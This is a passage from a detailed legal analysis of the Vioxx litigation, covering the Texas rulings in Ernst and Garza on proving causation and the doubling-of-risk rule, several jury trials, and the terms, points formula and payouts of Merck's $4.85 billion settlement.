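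The complaint about clarity is fair, because Payne offers no test for when arguing with the FDA over a label becomes manipulation. Every drug company has a financial interest in its label and argues about it, so the presumption would protect almost nobody if hard bargaining were enough to overcome it. The case against Merck was stronger because, while it disputed the wording with the FDA, it was also showing doctors a card that left out VIGOR and forbidding its representatives to discuss the trial.

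The Supreme Court of New Jersey gave a clearer answer ten years later in *In re Accutane Litigation* (2018), which concerned an acne drug made by Roche. The judges accepted Payne's exception, as they had in an earlier case, and added a more precise one. A plaintiff can also overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the company knew, or should have known, from new information that its drug was causally associated with a significant hazard, and failed to update the label. A company that updates its label reasonably and promptly keeps its protection. Under this exception, a court has to decide what the evidence was and when the company acted on it, which is easier than deciding whether a negotiation was manipulative.

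The court also considered whether the FDA's new powers had made such exceptions unnecessary. Since 2007 the agency has been able to order label changes and require further studies. But the judges cited a 2015 report by Congress's auditors, who estimated that the FDA had been late in reviewing more than half of the submissions on some 1,400 studies of drugs already on the market.

The court dismissed all 532 Accutane lawsuits before it, although the industry had feared that its ruling would allow weak claims. Roche had already warned doctors that the drug was associated with inflammatory bowel disease, and the plaintiffs' main objection was that the warning should have used the word "causes".

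## Ernst and Garza v. Merck on proving that the drug caused the heart attack

On 29 May 2008, the day Payne's court upheld John McDarby's compensation, an appeals court in Houston threw out a much larger verdict against Merck. The court found that Carol Ernst had not proved that her husband died of the kind of injury that Vioxx causes.

Robert Ernst was 59 and exercised vigorously. From September 2000 he took 25 mg of Vioxx a day for tendinitis in his hands. On 6 May 2001 he lost consciousness about an hour after going to bed, and he died soon afterwards. In 2005 a jury in Brazoria County, Texas, awarded his widow $24.45 million in compensation and $229 million in punitive damages. Texas limits punitive damages, so the trial judge cut the punitive award to about $1.65 million and entered judgment for $26.1 million.

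The jurors had heard a great deal about Merck's marketing. The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Carol A. Ernst* (2009), which replaced the 2008 opinion and reached the same result, describes a sales training game called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" and a list of doctors whom Merck hoped to "neutralize". Merck had also sent Robert Ernst's doctor the VIGOR article 18 days before Ernst died. None of this affected the outcome, because the judges decided the case on causation alone, and a company does not owe damages for an injury it did not cause, however badly it behaved.

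### The missing clot

The judges accepted that there was some evidence of general causation at a certain dose and duration, but Carol Ernst lost on specific causation. She argued that Vioxx had triggered a blood clot. She had to show that a clot killed her husband because the trial judge had excluded, as scientifically unreliable, evidence linking the drug to heart deaths without clots.

Maria Araneta, who performed the autopsy, had recorded the cause of death as an abnormal heart rhythm resulting from atherosclerosis, the build-up of plaque in the arteries. She found no clot and no crack in the plaque, where clots usually form. She also found no dead heart muscle, but the experts agreed that such damage takes at least six hours to become visible, and Ernst had died within an hour of his first symptoms.

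Carol Ernst's experts suggested that a clot had formed and then disappeared. It might have dissolved, or the paramedics might have dislodged it or broken it up during CPR. Araneta called this a "guess". Merck's pathologist, Thomas Wheeler, called the CPR theory "preposterous" and found no support for it in the medical literature. The arteries were so hard that Araneta had to soften them before slicing them, which made it unlikely that chest compressions had squeezed a clot loose. A cardiologist testifying for Merck said that the body takes 24 to 48 hours to dissolve a clot.

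Benedict Lucchesi, a pharmacologist on Ernst's side, tried to identify Vioxx as the cause by elimination. Robert Ernst had not smoked for over 15 years and had no family history of heart disease, and his widow's lawyers argued that his only remaining risk factors were his sex and the drug. The judges replied that ruling out risk factors does not rule out other causes. Nobody had ruled out his atherosclerosis. Ernst had no symptoms of it, but according to Wheeler, at least half of people with severe disease have none.

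The ruling is harsh in its treatment of the missing clot. Araneta had testified that she rarely finds a clot even when the heart muscle clearly shows a heart attack. If so, the absence of a clot in Ernst's arteries is weak evidence that there never was one. But Carol Ernst had the burden of proof, and she needed positive evidence of a clot. The intact plaque was also harder to explain than the missing clot. *Merck Escapes High Court Hearing In $26M Vioxx Suit* (McLernon, 2012) reported that the US Supreme Court declined to hear her case in April 2012.

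### The doubling rule

A clot that Vioxx caused looks like any other, so even a plaintiff with a confirmed clot may have only statistical evidence of the drug's role. The leading Texas case on such evidence is *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), in which a family blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for a child's birth defects. The Supreme Court of Texas applied *Havner* to Vioxx in 2011 in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al.*, with an opinion by Justice Nathan Hecht.

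In an example Hecht repeated from *Havner*, six in every 1,000 people get a disease without taking a drug, and nine in every 1,000 get it while taking the drug. Six of those nine cases would have been expected anyway, so the drug probably did not cause any given case. The drug becomes the more likely cause only when more than 12 in every 1,000 people taking it get the disease.

The formula for the share of cases due to the drug is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. In the example, nine cases against six is a relative risk of 1.5, and 0.5/1.5 is 33%. A relative risk of 1.92, as in the APPROVe trial, gives 48%. A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50%, which is not enough, because a civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. A relative risk of 5, the VIGOR figure for heart attacks, gives 80% if naproxen had no effect and 73% if it protected the heart as well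 as aspirin does.

The rule that Hecht drew from *Havner* has several parts. A plaintiff who relies on statistical studies must:

1. produce at least two properly designed studies, each showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk;
2. show that he or she resembles the people in those studies, including in dose and length of use;
3. exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty, where they can be excluded.

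Only a plaintiff who gets past the threshold can ask a judge to weigh the evidence as a whole.

### Leonel Garza's 25 days

Leonel Garza had his first heart attack about twenty years before he died, then had a quadruple bypass and later a stent. In the spring of 2001, when he was 71, he complained of pain and numbness in his left arm. His cardiologist gave him a week's supply of 25 mg Vioxx pills. His widow, Felicia, said a second doctor gave him 30 more eight days later. He died alone at his ranch 17 days after that, so he had taken the drug for at most 25 days.

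In April 2006 a jury awarded Garza's family $7 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $750,000. An appeals court in San Antonio first ruled for Merck because the family had not ruled out his existing heart disease as the cause. One of their lawyers told The Washington Times (2008) that this requirement was an "impossible burden". The court then replaced its opinion with one that accepted the evidence of causation but ordered a new trial for juror misconduct. A juror had admitted borrowing more than $12,000 from Felicia Garza.

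Unlike Carol Ernst, the Garza family had a coroner's report of two fresh clots, in different arteries, and a stress test from shortly before the death that showed Garza's heart was stable. Merck answered that its pathologist had examined the slides and seen bleeding inside the plaque instead of clots. The Supreme Court of Texas did not need to resolve this disagreement, because it decided that the family's studies failed at the first step.

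| Study | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Share due to Vioxx by the formula | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIGOR | About 5 | 80% | Twice Garza's dose, for a median of nine months |
| Shapiro's pooled analysis | 2.02 (1.14 to 3.55) | 50.5% | Mixed doses and durations, and dependent on VIGOR |
| The same without VIGOR | 1.19 (0.60 to 2.35) | 16% | No doubling, and not statistically significant |
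| APPROVe | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) | 48% | Just under 2, in a three-year trial |
| VICTOR | Over 3 | Over 67% | Only one study |

Hecht agreed with the family that VIGOR did not show that a shorter exposure to a lower dose was safe. In his view, it showed "nothing at all about significantly lesser exposure". As a scientific claim, that is too strong, because evidence that 50 mg is dangerous is some reason to suspect 25 mg, particularly when both doses suppress prostacyclin. But that evidence does not show how large Garza's risk was, and the rule depends on the size of the risk.

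In 2000, Deborah Shapiro, a Merck employee, carried out her pooled analysis, which compared heart attacks on Vioxx with those on other NSAIDs. Its result barely passed the threshold. The trial judge in McDarby's case thought a jury could find that Merck had kept an analysis from the FDA, probably this one. According to the transcript of a January 2010 hearing, published as the Texas Supreme Court's *Merck and Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2010), Merck's lawyer, Stephen Tipps, said that VIGOR had supplied 41% of the patient-years. He also said that the comparison with placebo showed neither a doubling nor a significant difference.

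APPROVe used Garza's dose and a placebo, but its relative risk fell 0.08 short of the threshold because Hecht used the figure for all confirmed clotting events. Garza had died of a heart attack, and APPROVe had 21 heart attacks on Vioxx against 9 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, that is a relative risk of about 2.5, with a rough confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.5, which is a statistically significant doubling. The family would still have lost on duration, because Hecht also relied on the lack of a significant difference before 18 months. The journal had by then withdrawn its 18-month claim, but nobody had shown a doubling within a month.

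The family's best study was VICTOR, a trial in patients with colorectal cancer. The family had only an email with two charts of preliminary results, because Merck had stopped the trial when it withdrew Vioxx. Hecht was willing to assume that VICTOR might qualify, but wrote that "another study is still necessary". Two trials closer in length to Garza's few weeks of use, ADVANTAGE and a six-week study called Protocol 090, had relative risks above 2 but too few events for the results to be statistically significant.

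The family's lawyer, Kevin Dubose, also argued that the studies were stronger evidence when considered together. Some used 25 mg, and others seemed to show harm soon after patients began taking the drug. Justice Harriet O'Neill asked why a plaintiff could not combine them. Tipps replied that two studies each had to meet every requirement. The court ruled for Merck without dissent.

### Can a drug cause heart attacks without doubling them?

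The family lost, in Hecht's words, because they "did not present reliable evidence of general causation". On its face, that means they had not shown that Vioxx could cause heart attacks at all, although the court in *Ernst* had accepted that it could at some dose and duration.

Lawyers on opposite sides of the wider debate agree that this is a mistake. Schachtman Law's *Confusion Over Causation in Texas* (2011) defends both the result and the use of the doubling rule for specific causation, but points out that smoking causes heart disease even though the relative risk is below 2. A large, well-run trial with a relative risk of 1.5 can be excellent evidence that a drug causes harm. The doubling rule matters only for the next step, which is using group results to decide whether the drug harmed a particular person.

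Rutgers law professor Steve Gold makes the same criticism in *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine*, a much more hostile account, and quotes a legal treatise's comment on the court's statement: "This cannot be correct." Schachtman Law treats the passage as a side remark that binds nobody, while Gold thinks the confusion led to worse rulings. Schachtman Law's reading is hard to reconcile with Hecht's own statement of why the family lost.

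His main example is *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific*, in which the Texas Supreme Court (2014) extended the rule to mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Timothy Bostic had breathed asbestos from several companies' products. The majority required proof that the one defendant's product alone had more than doubled his risk. If several products each add to a risk, none may double it, and then no company is liable. A concurring justice defended the ordinary burden of proof, warning against making such claims "almost impossible to prove or almost impossible to lose".

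On a more generous reading of *Garza*, the court was asking whether 25 mg could cause a heart attack within 25 days. That is a sensible question about general causation, and the family had little evidence on it, but the answer does not depend on whether the risk doubled.

### What a relative risk shows about one person

According to Gold, judges first adopted the doubling rule in 1982, in lawsuits claiming that a swine flu vaccine had caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The risk was very high soon after vaccination and then fell towards normal. The US government eventually accepted liability for cases that began while the relative risk was above 2 and contested later cases. The rule suited these lawsuits because neither side seriously disputed the link between the vaccine and the disorder, so both could use the threshold of 2.

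The formula measures extra cases. It equals the probability that the drug caused a particular case only under certain assumptions. One is that the drug never just hastens an injury that would have happened anyway, and this fits heart attacks badly. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts also count something as a cause if the injury would have happened later without it. A relative risk can miss such cases entirely.

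*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* has an example with two pairs of twins, in which one twin in each pair is exposed to a hazard. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies early, and the other dies later but before the study ends. Both twins in the second pair survive. The exposed and unexposed groups each have one death, so the relative risk of dying is 1 and the formula gives 0%, although the hazard brought one death forward.

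The same thing can happen with a drug. Suppose 12 in 1,000 people have a heart attack over three years without the drug and 18 in 1,000 do with it. The relative risk is 1.5, and by the formula, the drug caused six of the 18 heart attacks. If the drug also made six of the other 12 happen a year sooner, it helped cause 12 of the 18, or 67%. This is plausible for a patient like Garza, whose arteries were badly diseased.

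For this reason, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, treats the formula as a lower bound. A relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not if the plaintiff is typical of the people studied, but a relative risk below 2 does not by itself make causation unlikely. On this view, the Texas court wrongly treated a lack of proof almost as disproof.

Schachtman Law replies that such objections are "potentially true, but the burden remains on the proponent". This is a good answer to a plaintiff who offers only the possibility that a drug speeds up heart attacks. It is a less persuasive reason to exclude other evidence, such as an autopsy or a recent stress test, that might raise a probability from 48% to above 50%. At the hearing Justice David Medina asked whether other evidence could ever support a relative risk of 1.8 or 1.9. *Havner* had left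 that undecided, and Tipps urged the court to be "very wary" of allowing it.

The threshold also gives a false impression of precision. Shapiro's 2.02 passes it and APPROVe's 1.92 does not, though their confidence intervals are nearly the same. By the formula, Shapiro's interval corresponds to a share due to Vioxx of 12% to 72%, and APPROVe's to 16% to 68%. APPROVe was also the better study, since it was a single trial against placebo, so a judge applying the rule literally would prefer the weaker evidence.

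Gold also objects to the demand for similarity. Suppose studies find a relative risk of 8 at one dose and 1 at a quarter of that dose, and a plaintiff took half the higher dose. Scientists might sometimes have good grounds for estimating the risk in between, but the Texas rule does not let an expert do so. The rule is also one-sided. Plaintiffs have to exclude other causes that make the drug a less likely explanation, but they cannot use their own unusual vulnerability to argue that it is a more likely one unless somebody has studied people like them.

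Some cut-off is still easier to defend than none. If a drug's relative risk were 1.1, about ten in every 11 people who took it and had heart attacks would have had them anyway, on the formula's assumptions. Paying all of them would make the company liable mostly for harm it had not done. But under the rule, either everyone is paid or no one is. In APPROVe, 46 patients on Vioxx had clotting events, and by the formula, the drug caused about 22 of those events. Because the relative risk was 1.92, none of the 46 could use that trial to win in Texas, though all of them might have if it had been 2.1. Judge Jack Weinstein, who handled the Agent Orange litigation in 1984, favoured paying each person in proportion to the probability that the product had caused their injury. On APPROVe's figures, each person would receive 48% of their losses.

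The rule also means that a company in Texas might owe nothing to the people its drug injured, even if it failed to give a required warning. For example, a drug that raises the risk of heart attacks by half plainly needs a warning under the federal labelling regulation, and it could injure thousands of people because heart attacks are common.

### The studies that did not exist

Dubose told the justices no study had tested 25 mg for such a short time, and that "all we have is what Merck has done". He said internal emails showed Merck had kept people with heart disease out of a trial because including them would make the results look bad. When O'Neill asked whether including them would have raised the relative risk, Dubose said it was likely but admitted it was impossible to determine.

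Hecht answered that several of the studies did include patients with some history of heart disease and that "the absence of evidence cannot substitute for evidence". His logic is sound. As Schachtman Law points out, people with bad hearts have more heart attacks with or without Vioxx, so the drug could injure more of them even if it raised their relative risk no more than anyone else's. But Hecht's answer makes the patient bear the full consequences of a missing study, even when only the company could have run it, so a company that suspects its drug doubles the risk of a heart attack has less to fear from Texas juries if it never tests for that.

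That incentive may not have mattered much in Garza's case. If Vioxx doubled the risk of a heart attack from the first day, a 25-day trial would need around 235,000 people to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, based on the rate among placebo patients in APPROVe, and the rule requires two such studies. A trial of patients as ill as Garza, whose risk of a fatal heart attack his family's expert put at 1.4% to 2% a year, would need 30,000 to 45,000 people, but no ethics board should let a company test whether a drug causes fatal heart attacks in such patients.

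Scolnick's proposed trial of Vioxx against Tylenol, with 10,000 patients on each, would not have helped the Garzas. In the first 25 days, the Tylenol group would have had about two heart attacks, too few to reveal a doubled risk. After a year, a doubled risk would have meant about 54 heart attacks on Vioxx and 27 on Tylenol, which would have been a clear result for people who had taken the drug that long.

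## The jury trials and the $4.85 billion settlement

The Texas appeal rulings came too late to affect the settlement. When lawyers for Merck and the plaintiffs negotiated in 2007, they had conflicting jury verdicts to work from.

Negotiators use test trials to estimate how often juries side with the plaintiff and how large awards are after a judge reviews them. If plaintiffs win one trial in four and the typical award after review is $600,000, an average claim is worth about $150,000, less the cost of trying it. Both estimates are unreliable after only a few trials, and the Vioxx verdicts also depended on chance events, including an expert witness's expired credentials.

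### Humeston's two juries

Frederick Humeston of Boise, Idaho, had taken Vioxx for knee pain for less than 18 months when he had a heart attack in September 2001, before the label mentioned the VIGOR results. His first trial, in Atlantic City, ended in November 2005. The jurors decided that Merck had given doctors enough warning, and voted unanimously on three counts that it had not misled them about the drug's safety, according to *Vioxx Litigation Documents*, the UCSF Industry Documents Library's guide to a public archive of trial papers.

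Judge Carol Higbee threw out the verdict on 17 August 2006. JURIST's *New Jersey judge vacates Merck Vioxx trial win* (2006) reports that Humeston's lawyers had given her new evidence that Merck knew of a higher risk of heart attacks in people who took Vioxx for less than 18 months, and had withheld it during the trial. One of those lawyers, Christopher Seeger, said in The New York Sun's *Merck Stung With Two Legal Setbacks Over Vioxx* that Merck had falsely argued throughout the trial that patients had to take Vioxx for 18 months before their risk rose.

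The 18-month claim could have influenced the jurors' views on the warning as well as on causation. If Vioxx was harmless for the first 18 months, Merck had no risk to disclose to the doctor of a man who had taken it for less time. Two months before Higbee's ruling, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had withdrawn the published statement that supported the claim.

Humeston argued that Merck had failed to warn of the risk and had intentionally kept information about it from doctors and patients. In March 2007 a second jury found for him and his wife and awarded them $20 million in compensation. Both juries considered the same heart attack and the same conduct by Merck before it, so the different verdicts give some idea of how much the extra evidence mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the jurors were different too.

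### Plunkett and the Expression of Concern

Evelyn Irvin Plunkett's lawsuit was the first federal test case. Her husband, Richard Irvin, died of a heart attack on 15 May 2001, aged 53, after less than a month on Vioxx. Judge Fallon opened the trial on 29 November 2005 in Houston because Hurricane Katrina had forced his court out of New Orleans.

When the journal published its Expression of Concern during the jury's deliberations, Plunkett's lawyers asked for a mistrial. Fallon told them he would consider it, according to the news report that Beasley Allen reposted. He declared one on 12 December, but his reason was that the jurors could not agree. They had split 8 to 1 in Merck's favour, according to KFF Health News' *Federal Jury Clears Merck of Charges That COX-2 Drug Vioxx Caused User's Death*.

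Both sides prepared to use the Expression of Concern at the second trial, which began in New Orleans in February 2006. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that Merck's lead lawyer, Phil Beck, planned to show that VIGOR was "done the right way". Merck still defended leaving out the three heart attacks by citing the cut-off date, but the court had released an e-mail in which Curfman told the article's lead author that the journal would have expected an update anyway.

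Merck's lawyers mainly argued that Irvin already had clogged arteries and that his age, sex and diet put him at risk, an argument that did not depend on the article. On 17 February the jury found for Merck, rejecting the claim that short-term use of Vioxx had played a role in the death, according to The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co wins federal Vioxx case*. Jurors who reject causation need not decide whether the warning was adequate, so the verdict alone does not show what they thought of Merck's disclosure.

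In 2007 Fallon set this verdict aside as well, explaining his reasons in *Plunkett v. Merck & Co., Inc.*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. Barry Rayburn, a cardiologist testifying for Merck, had answered "yes" when Merck's lawyer asked if he was board-certified, but his certifications had expired. He admitted this six weeks later, under questioning in the trial of Cona's and McDarby's claims. Rayburn was the only Merck witness to give an express opinion on whether Vioxx had contributed to Irvin's death, and Fallon concluded that the false answer had kept Plunkett from presenting her case fully.

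Plunkett had also complained that Fallon barred her cardiologist and pathologist from telling the jury that Vioxx caused the death. Fallon stood by those rulings. The cardiologist could not name some of the studies he relied on, and the pathologist had no training in pharmacology. Fallon had also refused to postpone the trial so that she could find another expert. A verdict reached under these conditions is a poor guide to how other juries would decide similar heart attack cases.

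The Expression of Concern had mixed effects in court. Higbee relied on it, among other grounds, when she gave Humeston a new trial. Plunkett still lost her second trial, and Fallon did not rely on the notice when he granted her a third. The UCSF guide refers to the journal's "findings", which is too strong, since the editors had stated a concern that the VIGOR authors disputed. The notice was evidence about what Merck had told doctors, but it could not help a jury decide whether a few weeks of Vioxx had killed a man with diseased arteries.

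### Barnett and the size of an award

Gerald Barnett, a retired FBI agent from South Carolina, began taking Vioxx in 1999 for neck and back pain. He had a heart attack in September 2002, aged 58. A New Orleans jury gave its verdict in his case on 17 August 2006, the same day that Higbee revived Humeston's case.

In *Barnett v. Merck & Co., Inc.*, a jury in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that Merck had negligently failed to warn Barnett's doctors and that Vioxx had contributed to his injuries. The jurors also found, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that Merck had concealed information about the risks from those doctors. They rejected a claim of strict liability, under which a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Merck called these findings inconsistent, but Judge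 Fallon held that South Carolina law treats the claims separately.

Insurance Journal (2006) quoted the jury's finding that Merck had "knowingly misrepresented or failed to disclose" information. The "or" leaves unclear whether the jurors believed Merck had lied to the doctors or had only withheld information from them.

The jury awarded $50 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. Two weeks later, Fallon (2006) ordered a new trial on damages in *In Re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*. In June 2007 he decided that $600,000 was the most the jury could properly have awarded in compensation. Barnett had already retired, so he had lost no wages, and he had returned to golf and dancing the Carolina shag. Fallon did not change the punitive damages, and he offered Barnett a choice between $1.6 million and a new trial.

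The judge had cut the compensation by almost 99% but left the findings about concealment in place. His figure was probably more useful to the negotiators than the jury's, because it showed the most a judge thought a survivor's heart attack could be worth, at least for a retired man who had recovered well.

### The tally of verdicts

Barnett's verdict was the ninth in the Vioxx litigation, according to JURIST's *Federal jury awards $50 million in Vioxx negligence lawsuit* (2006). After that, Merck won more often. The table shows the trials that were not part of the Texas or McDarby appeals.

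| Trial | Verdict | What the jury decided about disclosure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humeston, first trial | November 2005 | Merck warned doctors adequately and did not mislead them | For Merck, later set aside |
| Plunkett, second trial | February 2006 | Unclear, because the jury rejected causation | For Merck, later set aside |
| Doherty | July 2006 | Merck warned doctors adequately and did not deliberately mislead them | For Merck |
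| Barnett | August 2006 | Merck failed to warn doctors and concealed information | $51 million, cut to $1.6 million |
| Smith | September 2006 | Merck warned adequately | For Merck |
| Dedrick | December 2006 | Merck warned doctors adequately | For Merck |
| Humeston, second trial | March 2007 | For Humeston, who alleged a failure to warn | $20 million in compensation |

The details of the Doherty and Dedrick verdicts come from JURIST's *Merck wins fourth Vioxx trial in New Jersey court* (2006) and *Jury finds Merck not liable in fifth federal Vioxx trial* (2006), and those of the Smith verdict come from California Healthline's *Federal Jury Rules in Favor of Merck in Vioxx Case*.

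By the November 2007 settlement, plaintiffs had won five verdicts: Ernst, McDarby, Garza, Barnett and, in a second trial, Humeston. Fallon told a July 2010 hearing in New Orleans that his court had held six trials between 2005 and 2007 and that state courts had held about twice as many. Of those roughly 18 trials, about 13 ended in a Merck win or a hung jury. The legal website FindLaw put Merck's recent odds of a complete win at better than 3 to 1.

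These odds come from the cases that went to trial, which were not a random sample. Both sides had to agree to the federal test cases. Judges had thrown out two of Merck's wins, but the plaintiffs' wins were no more secure, since Merck was still appealing the Ernst, Garza and McDarby verdicts when it settled.

At about eight trials a year, courts would also have needed more than 3,000 years to get through all the lawsuits.

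### The agreement, step by step

During the Ernst trial in August 2005, the journalist Roger Parloff asked the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, what he would advise Merck to do. Lanier said that it should "hang tough" for two years, until the deadlines for new lawsuits had passed in most states, and then settle everything at once. Parloff (2007) recalled this in *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* on the day Merck made such a settlement, a year later than Lanier had suggested.

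Merck calculated that the filing deadlines had expired in 42 states by then. An earlier offer might have attracted thousands of new claims. The delay would have helped an asbestos company less, because asbestos diseases can appear decades after exposure, whereas most of the evidence suggested that the risk from Vioxx lasted only while patients took it.

The two sides met more than 50 times in eight states, according to 6abc's *Vioxx settlement costs Merck $4.85-billion* (2007). In the agreement it signed on 9 November, Merck (2007) promised $4 billion for heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and $850 million for ischaemic strokes, which result from a blocked artery. These totals were fixed, however many claimants qualified to share them. Only people who had already sued, or had a written agreement with Merck suspending the deadline for suing, could take part.

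Lawyers first had to register every Vioxx client, including those who did not want to settle. BrownGreer, the law firm that administered the programme, counted 59,365 people in this census. Clients who wanted to join then signed away their right to sue, and Merck could cancel the whole agreement unless at least 85% joined from each of four groups:

- people claiming for heart attacks;
- people claiming for strokes;
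- people who said they had used Vioxx for more than 12 months;
- families claiming for a death.

These separate thresholds meant that Merck would not have to pay thousands of weak claims and still fight the strongest ones in court. Nearly nine in ten eligible people sent in enrolment papers, and many of the others abandoned their claims or had judges dismiss them.

Each claimant who joined then had to pass three tests, which the agreement calls gates:

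1. **Injury.** Medical records from the time had to show a heart attack, a sudden cardiac death or an ischaemic stroke.
2. **Duration.** A pharmacy or doctor had to have supplied at least 30 Vioxx pills within a period of 60 days before the event.
3. **Proximity.** There had to be evidence that the person took Vioxx within 14 days before the event.

Claimants did not have to prove that the patient had swallowed the pills. A pharmacy having dispensed 30 pills in the previous 56 days, for example, was enough to meet the third test. The 14-day window resembles the one in APPROVe.

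The tests replaced almost everything a plaintiff had to prove in court, including the failure to warn and causation. Within the programme, Merck also gave up its defences based on the learned intermediary rule, preemption and the scientific knowledge of the time. A sudden death like Robert Ernst's could pass the injury test without a clot, and Leonel Garza's 37 pills would have met the duration test.

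### One claimant's points

Claimants who passed received points, and the value of a point depended on the total number awarded. BrownGreer started from a grid based on the claimant's age, length of use and severity of injury. It then adjusted the points for the date of the event and for how regularly the person had received the pills, and finally deducted points for other risk factors.

The agreement includes a worked example of a 50-year-old who had a heart attack on 4 April 2001 after using Vioxx for between 18 and 30 months. The injury is at the second most serious of six levels, which could mean at least 30 days in hospital.

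| Step | Adjustment | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points from the grid | – | 572.92 |
| Heart attack after 9 March 2000 but before the new label took effect | +15% | |
| Pills supplied for only 58% of the previous year's days | −10% | 601.57 after both adjustments |
| Obesity | −17.5% | 496.30 |
| High cholesterol, under control | −20% | 397.04 |
| High blood pressure, under control | −20% | 317.63 |
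| Unspecific family history of heart disease | −15% | 269.98 |

The first two adjustments add up to 5%, and each later deduction applies to what is left. BrownGreer eventually set the value of a heart attack point at $1,865.01, so this claimant would have received about $503,500 before legal fees. Without the four risk factors, the payment would have been about $1.12 million.

Those deductions are hard to justify using the trial data. If Vioxx multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount, it causes the same share of heart attacks among people with high blood pressure as among people without it. The deductions make more sense as a prediction about juries, who can easily blame a heart attack on the patient's weight or blood pressure. Even so, the formula avoided the all-or-nothing result of the Texas rule, since claimants with other plausible causes usually still received some money, though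 less.

The adjustment for the date is the only part of the formula that reflects what Merck had told doctors:

| When the person took Vioxx and had the event | Adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Event on or before 9 March 2000 | −20% |
| Event between 10 March 2000 and 13 April 2002 | +15% |
| Use began before the new label, event came after it | None |
| Use began after the new label | −15% |

The first date, 9 March 2000, is the day Scolnick e-mailed about the cardiovascular events, so the highest rate covers the two years in which Merck had the VIGOR results but the label did not mention them. If the claimant in the example had started Vioxx after the label changed, the payment for the same injury would have been about $360,000, or $144,000 less.

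Two of the federal verdicts fit this scale. Barnett, who won, had started Vioxx before the label changed and had his heart attack afterward. Robert Smith, who lost, had his heart attack in February 2003, about four months after he started the drug, so he began under the new label. A lawyer negotiating the schedule would have noticed these verdicts, although two trials cannot establish a pattern.

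### Thirty pills against 18 months

Merck had argued at trial that Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk only after 18 months of use, but it agreed to pay people who had received only a month's supply, which Insurance Journal (2007) called "a big concession".

The grid shows how little of the 18-month position survived. For the most serious heart injuries, the starting points in the youngest age group were:

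| Length of use | Starting points |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 2 months | 666.67 |
| 2 to 6 months | 750.00 |
| 6 to 18 months | 833.33 |
| 18 to 30 months | 916.67 |
| More than 30 months | 1,000.00 |

Passing 18 months of use added only 10% to a claimant's points. Someone who had used Vioxx for less than two months started with two-thirds of the points of someone who had used it for three years. The gap could be wider, because people who had received pills for at least 71% of days earned a 20% bonus, but only if they had used the drug for more than two months. With that bonus, the three-year user would have 1,200 points and the short-term user 56% as many.

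Merck had not formally changed its scientific position, and it kept all its defences against any claimant who left the programme and went back to court. It had a practical reason to include short-term users, whose claims were part of the litigation it wanted to end. In Humeston, a jury had just awarded $20 million in a short-term user's case.

### What claimants received

In the end, 15,287 of the 48,362 claims, about a third, failed the three tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that 10,000 to 15,000 claimants were unlikely to qualify, according to California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*.

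The firm BrownGreer applied the tests strictly and passed only 14,705 claims. A committee with three members chosen by Merck and three by the plaintiffs' lawyers could overrule it, and Merck could also admit some claimants on its own. Together, the committee and Merck let in another 18,314, more than half of those who qualified. Merck could be flexible because the settlement total was fixed. Each extra claimant reduced the other claimants' payments but cost Merck nothing and removed a possible lawsuit.

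| | Heart attacks and cardiac deaths | Strokes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that passed | 20,611 of 30,499 | 12,464 of 17,863 |
| Value of one point | $1,865.01 | $1,833.32 |
| Average payment | $186,825 | $61,165 |
| Average payment for the most common injury level | $146,648 | $53,518 |

The averages leave out people with very few points, most of whom received about $5,000 or less. Payments to families claiming for a cardiac death ranged from $18,743 to almost $1.8 million. The first payments went out in August 2008 and the final stroke payments in June 2010.

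FindLaw had objected that claimants had to give up their rights before anyone knew what a point was worth, with estimates ranging from below $1,000 to above $2,500. It also warned that someone who had a real heart attack might receive far less than $50,000. The average payment was much higher, but the objection was sound because claimants could not have known that when they signed, and some did receive far less than $50,000.

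The settlement payments were similar to what the test trials suggested a claim was worth. With a one in four chance of winning and Fallon's figure of $600,000 for Barnett, an average heart attack claim would be worth $150,000. Successful claimants received more than that, but the average across all 30,499 heart attack claims, including those that failed, was about $118,000. The comparison is rough and relies on a single award, but the settlement was not obviously low compared with what a plaintiff could expect from a trial.

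### Lawyers' fees and the duty to each client

Fallon capped the fees of the claimants' own lawyers at 32% of the payment, the rate in a payment worksheet from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The 50-year-old in the example would pay about $161,000 in fees and keep about $342,000, before expenses and any medical bills the person still had to repay. Lawyers who did work that benefited all the plaintiffs, such as running the test trials, could share up to 8% of the payments, which came out of the other lawyers' fees, not the clients' share.

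A more serious dispute concerned the lawyers' obligations. Any lawyer who enrolled a client had to promise to recommend the programme to "100% of the Eligible Claimants" he or she represented. If a client refused, the lawyer had to take all necessary steps, as far as professional rules allowed, to withdraw from the case and give up any financial interest in it.

Merck's reason for this was understandable, because without such a term a firm with 500 clients could settle 490 weak cases and use the proceeds to try the ten best. But a lawyer owes each client independent advice, and the right advice for a healthy non-smoker who had a heart attack in 2001 may be wrong for someone with diabetes who had received 30 pills. A lawyer with hundreds of enrolled clients could also lose a large fee if Merck rejected the enrolments because the lawyer had broken these terms. A client who declined the settlement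 would probably have to find another lawyer to take on Merck.

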